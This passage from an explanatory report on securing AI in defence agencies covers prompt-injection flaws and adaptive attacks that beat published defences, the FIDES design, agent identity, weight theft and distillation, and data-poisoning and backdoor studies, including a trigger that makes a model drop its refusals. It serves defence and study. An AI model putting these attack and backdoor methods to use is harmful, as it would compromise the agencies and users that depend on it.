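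A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The outgoing request came from the service's own computers, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and it was fixed in early August, with no sign of a public campaign against victims. An agency that rents its assistant might also miss such requests unless its contract gives it the supplier's logs.

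### How defences hold up against a persistent attacker

Most developers of defences against injection have tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a harder test on 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and revised the input. They made the revisions by following the model's internal gradients, training another model by trial and error, running an evolutionary search, or asking people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

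The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero. Three of the defences work through the prompt alone, and two of these mainly target prompt injection. One marks parts of the text by source, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. The old attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

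These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on a different benchmark. They also don't show the resources an attack would require, since Nasr and colleagues aimed only to find out whether each defence could be broken.

The results of a public contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) look far more reassuring. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly less vulnerable.

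The two results are compatible because one measures how often a single attempt succeeds and the other measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who sends 200 different emails, as a foreign intelligence service can, has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. Newer models are still vulnerable to repeated attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which about a third of attacks succeeded against even the most robust model when the attacker had enough tries.

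In an April 2026 study that extracted secrets from three commercial models, ordinary code was a better defence than the models themselves. The researchers tested nine defences against more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that lasted was a program that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A filter like this works best on text that can be specified in advance, such as a password. It would have more trouble catching an informant's report that the model had paraphrased.

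### A defence by design: FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that doesn't need the model to resist injection. It applies ideas from Bell–LaPadula and Biba in the software around the model. Every piece of data gets two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written it.

An ordinary agent puts everything it reads into one long conversation with the model. Under strict labelling, a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can do nothing important from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the plans. When an analyst asks it to summarise the three newest field reports and send the summary to her section chief, the work goes like this:

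1. The planning model reads her request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the reports.
2. The reports are untrusted, so FIDES stores their text in a variable, a named slot in memory, and shows the planning model only the name.
3. The planning model passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for a summary.
4. The summary goes into a new variable that inherits the reports' labels. It is untrusted, and only people who may read all three reports may read it.
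5. The planning model asks to send the new variable to the section chief.
6. Ordinary code checks the request. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the analyst, so both are trusted, and the section chief is on the list of readers. The message goes out.

If an attacker plants text in a report asking for the files to go elsewhere, that text never reaches the planning model, so the attacker can't choose who receives the message. The text does reach the isolated model, which may then write a bad summary for the message. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an email that causes an empty summary.

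Some tasks require the planning model to know something about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the isolated model to answering yes or no. A single yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so an agency could reasonably allow the planning model to act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without checks and 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, the benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined each one and judged that none was real.

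The table shows the cost, as the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (messaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent completes an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the four workplaces, and FIDES completes 50 per cent. Part of the loss comes from a weak model mixing up its variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the success rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and current models would probably do better.

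The rest of the loss is by design, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES exists to prevent. Military staff work is full of such tasks, since an order is a file of instructions. A headquarters could avoid this problem by labelling its own signed orders as trusted, but the defence would then depend on nobody forging one.

The zero result comes from a test in which the labels matched the attacks perfectly, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. An agency would have to guess where attacks will come from. FIDES also doesn't hide the order of its tool calls, and an observer could infer a little from that.

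There is little evidence from outside Microsoft on defences of this type. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which also checks an agent's tool calls outside the model. An attack designed to beat Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, no better than the standard attack's 4.2 per cent. The researchers warned that they had tried one weak attack on one weak model, so the low figure may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the defence.

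### Whose name does an agent act under?

Searching with the analyst's permissions fixed the problem in the harbour example. The easiest way to do this is to give the assistant her login, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of its identity specialists, warns against it. If the assistant uses her account, the log can't show whether she or the software deleted a folder, and the assistant gets all of her access, including access the task doesn't need.

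Delegation is the better arrangement. The agent has its own identity, and for each task it receives a token, a digital pass that names both the agent and the person it is working for. The token permits only what both are allowed to do. The archive would then let the harbour assistant open a file if the analyst is allowed to read it and the assistant's task requires it, and the log would record that the assistant opened it for her. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, already supports much of this.

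NIST's specialists also want to end the habit of using long-lived keys. Teams often get an agent working by pasting in a key that never expires, and anyone who finds the key in a settings file can use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

An agent that asks permission before every step may not keep a human in charge, because people who are asked too often start to click "allow" without reading. The log then records the officer's approval of steps the officer did not consider.

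NIST's formal work on agents began with the February 2026 concept paper, which listed questions and invited comments until 2 April. One of the hardest was how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. A payroll program needs the same three tables every month, but an agent investigating a supply shortage may need files nobody anticipated. Companies that answered a parallel NIST request broadly agreed that the agency's existing identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

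The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth published it on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, and Biometric Update summarises the principles in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, people step in when the stakes rise, and the agent can't alter the record of what it did. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, the same division FIDES makes between its policy checks and its planning model.

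NIST acknowledges that today's standards don't fully meet every tenet. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE, the project is still taking comments and has not yet published the practice guide that would show agencies how to build such a system. An agency that deploys agents in December 2026 has to work out how to build one itself.

### Protecting the weights

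Access to a model's answers is one thing and access to its weights another. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without logins, limits or logs. RAND, a US research institute, set out how to prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), when the question mainly concerned AI companies. It defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers making a moderate effort, without singling out the target
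- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states

The scale differs from the ratings in the Risk Management Framework, which measure how much harm a loss would do. A ministry needs both. The theft of the photograph sorter's weights might do serious harm even if only one foreign service wanted them, while every foreign service would want a leading commercial model on a military network.

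RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people near them and hardening the software that answers queries. Their size also protects large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the server can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for some 16,000 words of answers, copying the weights would take about 116 days. Copying a 100-megabyte image classifier at the same rate would take about 17 minutes. Small military models, which often travel on equipment that an enemy can capture, therefore need other safeguards, such as encryption.

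In section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on the theft and sabotage of AI by hostile states. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the agency's director must identify the vulnerabilities specific to AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for this work, according to Lawfare. The section sets no deadline and lets the director publish at classified levels, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the guidance exists.

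Distillation is a way to copy what a model does without access to its weights. Someone sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies often do this to their own models to make cheaper versions, but it is an attack when an outsider does it without permission. Access control is a poor defence because the questions come from authorised accounts. The supplier has to look for patterns instead, such as hundreds of new accounts sending questions on the same subjects in turn.

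The White House named "malicious distillation attacks" in NSPM-11 and gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies against such threats. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better security at data centres. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an earlier White House memorandum on the subject, dated 23 April, and a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS thinks the April memorandum should also have covered access to the advanced chips needed to train a copy, and how to hold offenders accountable.

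The memorandum's stated aim is a lasting AI advantage over every adversary. A distilled copy that is somewhat worse than the original narrows that lead without closing it, but on the battlefield a rough copy may be all an enemy needs. Someone who has captured a drone can query its classifier an unlimited number of times, train a copy on its answers, and use the copy to look for inputs that fool the original, as a thief could with stolen weights.

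## How is the data that an AI system learns from and uses protected?

Enemies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but they can also target the data behind it. They can read the data to learn what a government knows, or alter it to change how the model behaves. Altering the data works because a model learns its rules from examples, so anyone who controls the examples has some control over the rules.

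The main official advice is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The agency's AI Security Center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Nobody has to follow it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement of 22 May, only encourages agencies, defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it. The agencies divide the risks into three areas:

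- **Data supply chain:** outsiders supply data that is wrong or tampered with, or somebody alters it after it arrives.
- **Maliciously modified data:** attackers poison the training material. The agencies also put some faults here that need no attacker, such as duplicates and missing descriptions.
- **Data drift:** the data that a working system receives stops resembling the data it learned from.

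They recommend ten practices. Eight are ordinary information security measures: reliable sources with a record of origin, hashes, signatures, access limits, encryption, certified storage, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The other two are processing data on trusted infrastructure and using techniques that hide individual records. The table lists the main threats and safeguards for each of the four stages in the life of the data.

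| Stage | Threat | Main safeguards | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A supplier, or someone who has taken over a source, provides poisoned data | Provenance records, hash checks on download, a signature on arrival | Data that was bad before anyone hashed it |
| Training | An insider or intruder alters or copies the files | Encryption, access limits and logs, a signed record of changes | A bad change by someone entitled to make it |
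| Use | Staff type secrets into the wrong tool, outsiders draw out training data, or retrieved documents carry prompt injections | Approved tools, labels on outputs, monitoring of queries | Facts that the model memorised and repeats to the wrong user |
| Disposal | Someone recovers data or weights from old equipment | Erasure, destruction of encryption keys | Copies that nobody listed |

### How a hash and a signature expose a changed file

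The hash check that would have detected the swapped weights on the drone also works on data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Capitalizing one letter changes the whole string, and so would changing one label in a set of 100,000 photographs.

A digital signature exposes an intruder who replaces the recorded hash along with the file. Suppose a mapping agency sends labelled photographs to the unit with the photograph sorter:

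1. The mapping agency computes the hash of the photographs and labels.
2. It holds two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everybody. Its software combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
3. It sends the photographs, the labels and the signature.
4. The unit recomputes the hash from the files that arrived.
5. The unit's software uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

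If an intruder changes a label on the way, the hash in step 4 comes out different and the test fails. The intruder can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key. The unit needs to be sure that the public key really belongs to the mapping agency, so the NSA recommends using trusted certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys. It also recommends signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break.

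A single hash for the whole delivery lets the unit detect that something changed but not what. A separate hash for each photograph would let it identify the altered one.

Legitimate edits, such as cropping a photograph, also change a file's hash, so the NSA wants staff to store the edited version as a new entry, document the change and have the person who made the change sign it. These entries go into a ledger that people can add to but not edit. Commonly, each entry in such a ledger includes the hash of the previous entry, so rewriting an old entry breaks every later one. Staff check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, they abort the run and audit the data.

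A hash check does not detect copying, because a copied file has the same hash as the original. Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the copy, and access logs show which account opened the file and when. Encryption does not stop an employee who has a valid login and the key, so only the log can help trace a theft by that person.

The larger limit is that a hash is calculated from the characters in a file and can't show whether they are true. If a clerk at the mapping agency labels 40 ambulances as trucks on Monday and the agency signs the set on Tuesday, the signature will keep passing every check even though the labels are wrong. The NSA acknowledges the same limit in content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a file is authentic but can't show that what it depicts is true.

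Provenance records are useful even when the data was bad from the start. Once someone notices a mislabelled ambulance, the unit can look up who labelled it, remove everything else that clerk labelled, and retrain the model without that data.

### How attackers reach public data

Most language models learn largely from the public web, and the NSA describes two cheap ways to tamper with collections drawn from it.

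Split-view poisoning exploits data sets that are lists of links. A curator checks the images when compiling the list, but the registrations of some websites later lapse. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and put different images there, which everyone who downloads the set afterwards will receive. Buying enough addresses to poison a data set often costs about $1,000, and for one well-known image collection it cost $60. Hashes prevent this if the curator records one for each image when compiling the list and downloaders discard any image that doesn't match.

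In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker alters data shortly before it is collected. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot twice a month, and an attacker can edit pages just beforehand, leaving volunteers no time to undo the damage. Industry analysts estimated that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Hashing the snapshot would not remove bad edits already in it. The NSA suggests that sites randomise the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

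Data crawled from the open web is even harder to protect, because it has no curator and no original version to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, and they advise organisations that can't check crawled data not to use it. Few ministries could follow that advice strictly, since any that rents a commercial language model is using crawled data indirectly.

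### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a poisoning attack needs a fixed share of a model's training data. Researchers used to describe attacks by this share, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

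Researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with the trigger. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text.

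Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data created a backdoor in models of every size tested, but adding 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both.

The study's experiments on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, were the closest to what agencies do. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so it would have passed an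 ordinary accuracy test.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The researchers did not check whether a backdoor planted during the original training survives later safety training, and they say that earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. A more complicated behaviour, such as an agent leaking files in particular circumstances, might need many more documents.

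The percentage of poisoned data can also matter more than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that made a model express more love of Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. Both sets were 40% poisoned, and the researchers concluded that the percentage determines the result in their setting. The attack failed with some pairs of subjects, including the reverse pair, in which Catholicism was the trigger and Reagan the target. A security officer can't rely on either rule alone, but for a large data set it is safer to assume that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, whatever the size of the set.

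### When clean data makes the poison stronger

The NSA lists adding clean data as one defence against data poisoning, so that good examples outnumber a small number of poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that mixing clean data with the poison did little to weaken its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which mixing in clean data created the problem.

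In the main experiment, researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so no example contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to no others.

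Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

In an experiment closer to the photograph sorter, researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They trained a small image classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits. The classifier then mistook 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made the mistake.

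According to the researchers, the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (number lists) and the trigger (Michael), so the model can learn to associate the German with either. Associating it with the task is easier because the task fills most of the example. If the model does this, no German appears in ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. The clean examples have the same task but no German, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves Michael.

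They put this into a formula for L, the fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

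| Clean examples added | L, same kind of task (q = 1) | L, unrelated data (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The constants are not measurements, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. The formula also can't explain why enough poisoned data worked without any clean data in some experiments.

The language experiments used two small open models and poison that the researchers made themselves. The German effect disappeared when the researchers switched to a simpler training algorithm, and they have not tested larger models or training from scratch. They also cite earlier work in which clean data did help, including an experiment where taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased source nearly removed the effect. Adding clean data can therefore weaken the effect of poison, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and an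 agency cannot easily tell in advance which will happen.

### What this means for an agency that adapts a commercial model

An agency that buys an AI system depends on the supplier's training data, which it cannot access, as well as on its own data. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a supplier can honestly sign one without having noticed 250 compromised documents among billions.

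The agency can inspect its own fine-tuning data, but a small sample can miss poisoned reports. If an attacker has planted 250 of its 50,000 field reports (0.5 per cent), a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 39 per cent chance of drawing at least one. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to about 99 per cent, but the reviewer still has to recognise a planted report. A reviewer would notice random gibberish but not a poisoned list of numbers generated by a model told to speak German.

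Clarke and colleagues conclude that checking a batch of data by itself may miss effects that appear only after mixing. A contractor's batch and an agency's archive might each pass every test, yet a model trained on both could have a backdoor. Testers therefore need to examine the model after the final mix and again after each addition.

They also suggest removing marks that identify a source, such as a contractor's template or tag, before combining data, because such a mark could become the trigger. They haven't tested this. Removing the marks could conflict with provenance tracking, which depends on knowing where each item came from, unless the agency keeps the origin of each report in its ledger and out of the text that the model reads. The agency can also run its tests with and without each contractor's template, which would expose a trigger that is one of those marks but not a phrase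 known only to an attacker.

### Telling drift from an attack

When a model gets worse, the NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change probably means drift and sudden, dramatic change probably means that somebody is interfering. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it can be wrong in both cases. Drift can happen overnight, as in one of the agencies' own examples, where a data feed changes from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also feed in bad data slowly, and a backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

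If accuracy drops, staff can also use the ledger to check whether a new data source, a new format or an unexplained edit came shortly before. For ordinary drift, the agencies recommend statistically comparing new data with the training data and retraining on current data. The retraining data needs the same checks as the original set, and so does any user feedback the developers train on.

### What a model reveals about its training data

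A model can leak its training data even if nobody copies a file. If a passage in the training data is distinctive or appears many times, a language model may learn to reproduce it word for word. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to output hundreds of passages from its training data, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. If an intelligence unit fine-tuned an assistant on reports that named an informant, a user might get the name by typing the start of the right sentence. The permissions on the original reports would not prevent this, because the model's weights don't record who may read which information.

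Membership inference, the attack in the earlier submarine example, reveals only whether a particular item was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Suppose a sonar classifier usually gives its answers 80 per cent confidence on recordings of one type of submarine, but 99 per cent on a particular recording. The higher score suggests the navy has that recording. One high score proves little, so a careful attacker trains similar models with and without the recording to see how much its inclusion normally changes the score. In a related attack, model inversion, the attacker works backwards from many outputs to reconstruct details of the training data.

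Data masking, which the NSA recommends, replaces names and other sensitive details with realistic made-up ones before training. This works for an informant's name but not for sensitive details that the model has to learn.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the result of training. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training. For any two data sets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome with one is at most e^ε times its probability with the other. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget requires more noise. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a record was in the data can become at most 52.5 per cent sure if ε is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1, and 95 per cent if it is 3.

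The noise reduces accuracy, a trade-off that the agencies acknowledge. The usual guarantee also covers one record at a time. If 100 reports mention the same secret airfield, hiding any one of them does not hide the airfield. This makes the guarantee less useful to an intelligence service, whose important facts tend to appear in many reports.

### Aggregation and classified models

Aggregation, the risk raised by the photograph sorter's index, can also arise without AI. In early 2018, analysts noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, although no single route was secret. The American order on classified information, Executive Order 13526, addresses this risk by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that needs protection and that the items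 don't reveal separately.

AI makes it easy to compile sensitive information from routine records. An assistant with access to fuel orders, leave rosters and spare-parts requests could reveal which squadron is about to deploy. The Department of Defense wants security staff, data scientists, data owners and the officials who decide classification to discuss this risk together. This makes sense because the data scientists know what the model can combine and the classification officials know which combinations are sensitive. Such discussions are harder for a general assistant, because its users may ask it to combine anything.

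The NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally be classified at the same level as its input. An answer drawn from Secret reports would therefore be Secret, even if it contained only the words "three trucks". Agencies should treat the input's level as a minimum, because combining pieces of information can reveal something more sensitive than any one of them.

A model trained on Secret data may have memorised some of it, and no test can establish that it hasn't. The safe course is to handle the model's weights as Secret too, which means keeping them on Secret networks, limiting access to cleared staff and disposing of them as classified material. The Department of Defense similarly requires retired systems to be properly destroyed because of their exposure to data and the amount of it they bring together.

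An agency that fine-tunes a chatbot on Secret reports can no longer offer it to uncleared staff, even for drafting leave notices. It can avoid this by keeping the model unclassified and letting it retrieve Secret documents when a cleared user asks, because retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. The agency then has to protect the search index and the logs as Secret, and the model may lack some of the skill that training would have given it.

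### What staff may put into generative tools

The most specific American rules on data in use are in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (DoW) software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It bars staff from entering non-public information into a generative AI tool unless the tool is on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it. The ban covers code, configuration scripts, schematics and documentation as well as classified papers. A coding assistant running on a contractor's own account would not qualify, even if its security were excellent.

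Approved services for proprietary software development must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train public or outside models. They must also let the Pentagon audit and monitor their use. The training rule addresses memorisation, since a model can't repeat a schematic from training data that never included it. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the restrictions reflect officials' concern about leaks as commercial AI tools spread.

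The DoW instruction also classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for it, and it must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. These rules apply regardless of the model's quality, which is sensible given the poisoning experiments, since a poisoned coding model would write normal code until its trigger appeared.

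Teams must record the models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software, and keep that record in the evidence file with the list of software components. If researchers later find a backdoor in one version of a model, the department can look up which projects used it. However, the requirement applies to each software effort rather than each piece of code, so a team that used five models in a year would know it had a problem but not which parts of its program to replace.

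The instruction exempts research and early prototypes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use, and offices can apply for exceptions. Its data rule is in a section on software development, so it applies most clearly to programmers. An officer using AI to draft a memo has to look to other rules, such as the Navy's limits on what staff may type into GenAI.mil.

A case from the summer of 2025 illustrates the risk of exceptions. Madhu Gottumukkala was then acting director of CISA, which had co-written the data guidance that May. CISA confirmed that he used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to its block on the chatbot, according to Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version and set off automatic security warnings. This account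 relies on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

The documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only", according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. The reports describe an internal DHS review of whether the upload had exposed government information. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Gottumukkala about it on 5 February.

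If the reports are right, the monitoring worked and the warnings went off, but a warning after an upload can't bring the file back from the supplier's servers. The department-wide block would have prevented the upload, but the exception removed it for someone with access to sensitive contracts. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and staff who use a chatbot on their own phones set off no warnings.

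### Deleting data

At the end of a system's life, the NSA recommends erasing drives by overwriting them, clearing every block of storage, or using cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key so that nobody can read the data left behind. The Department of Defense uses cryptographic erasure for data in the cloud, where an agency can't remove and shred a supplier's disks. It works only if the data was encrypted from the start and nobody has kept a copy of the key. The department's disposal list also covers test results, software containers and web applications, which are easier to forget than the training files.

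Deleting data conflicts with the ledger because nobody is supposed to edit it. The NSA accepts that agencies using a ledger may still need to delete older material. An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping the photographs in ordinary storage and only their hashes in the ledger. It can then delete a photograph and still prove which file it used.

Deleting a training file also does not change a model already trained on it. Suppose an ally lends the photograph unit 8,000 images and later withdraws permission to use them. The unit can erase the images in minutes, but the model's weights will still reflect them. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without them, which the unit can do only if its provenance records show which images came from the ally.

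## What evidence shows that an AI system can be relied on under attack?

Hashes, signatures and provenance records help an agency prove which data and model it has. An official deciding whether to approve the system also needs to know how it will behave under attack. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what its owner claims and resists attack.

### A claim, its evidence and the reasoning between them

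Engineers often present assurance as a written case, made up of claims, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects the two. The practice comes from safety engineering. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require such a case for offshore installations, and its Ministry of Defence asks for safety cases for military equipment. A short case for the photograph sorter might look like this:

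| Claim | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter finds at least 92 per cent of vehicles | It found 940 of 1,000 in photographs it had not seen in training | If the true rate were below 92 per cent, fewer than 2 tests in 100 would give a score this high |
| The sorter in use is the one that staff tested | The hash of the weights and the software versions match the test record | An unchanged model on unchanged software should give the same answers |
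| The test photographs resemble the ones it will receive | Staff drew them at random from last year's archive | The unit still watches the same places with the same cameras |
| An enemy cannot easily hide a vehicle from it | Testers spent three weeks painting and covering vehicles, and hid 2 of 40 | An enemy with similar skill, time and knowledge would probably do no better |

Writing the case out lets a reader challenge each claim separately. If last year's archive has no photographs of snow, the third claim fails for winter, and the unit can either test winter photographs or limit its claim to the months it has tested. The claim about hiding vehicles is the weakest, because it depends on how good the testers were.

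The work that produces this evidence is called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV):

- **Testing** is running the system and recording what happens.
- **Evaluation** is judging whether the results are good enough for the mission.
- **Verification** is checking the system against its written requirements.
- **Validation** is checking that it meets its users' real needs.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. If the requirement was to find vehicles, but the analysts mostly need to find vehicles under camouflage nets, the sorter could meet the requirement and still be of little use to them.

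NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. The 940 photographs are evidence of reliability, but only the painted vehicles are evidence of robustness against an enemy. A team that runs out of time will probably drop the painted-vehicle test because it is the slowest.

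### Why a trained model is harder to assure than ordinary code

Suppose a login page must lock an account after five wrong passwords. This requirement is complete, so a tester can try four, five and six wrong passwords and then read the code that counts them. If a programmer later changes the page's colour, a quick check will confirm that the counting still works.

Nobody can write such a requirement for the photograph sorter, because it would have to define in pixels what a lorry looks like from above. The team has examples instead of a full specification, so it can't list all the cases to check. The sorter's failures are also statistical. If the login page miscounts, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code, but no such line causes the sorter to miss 60 vehicles in 1,000.

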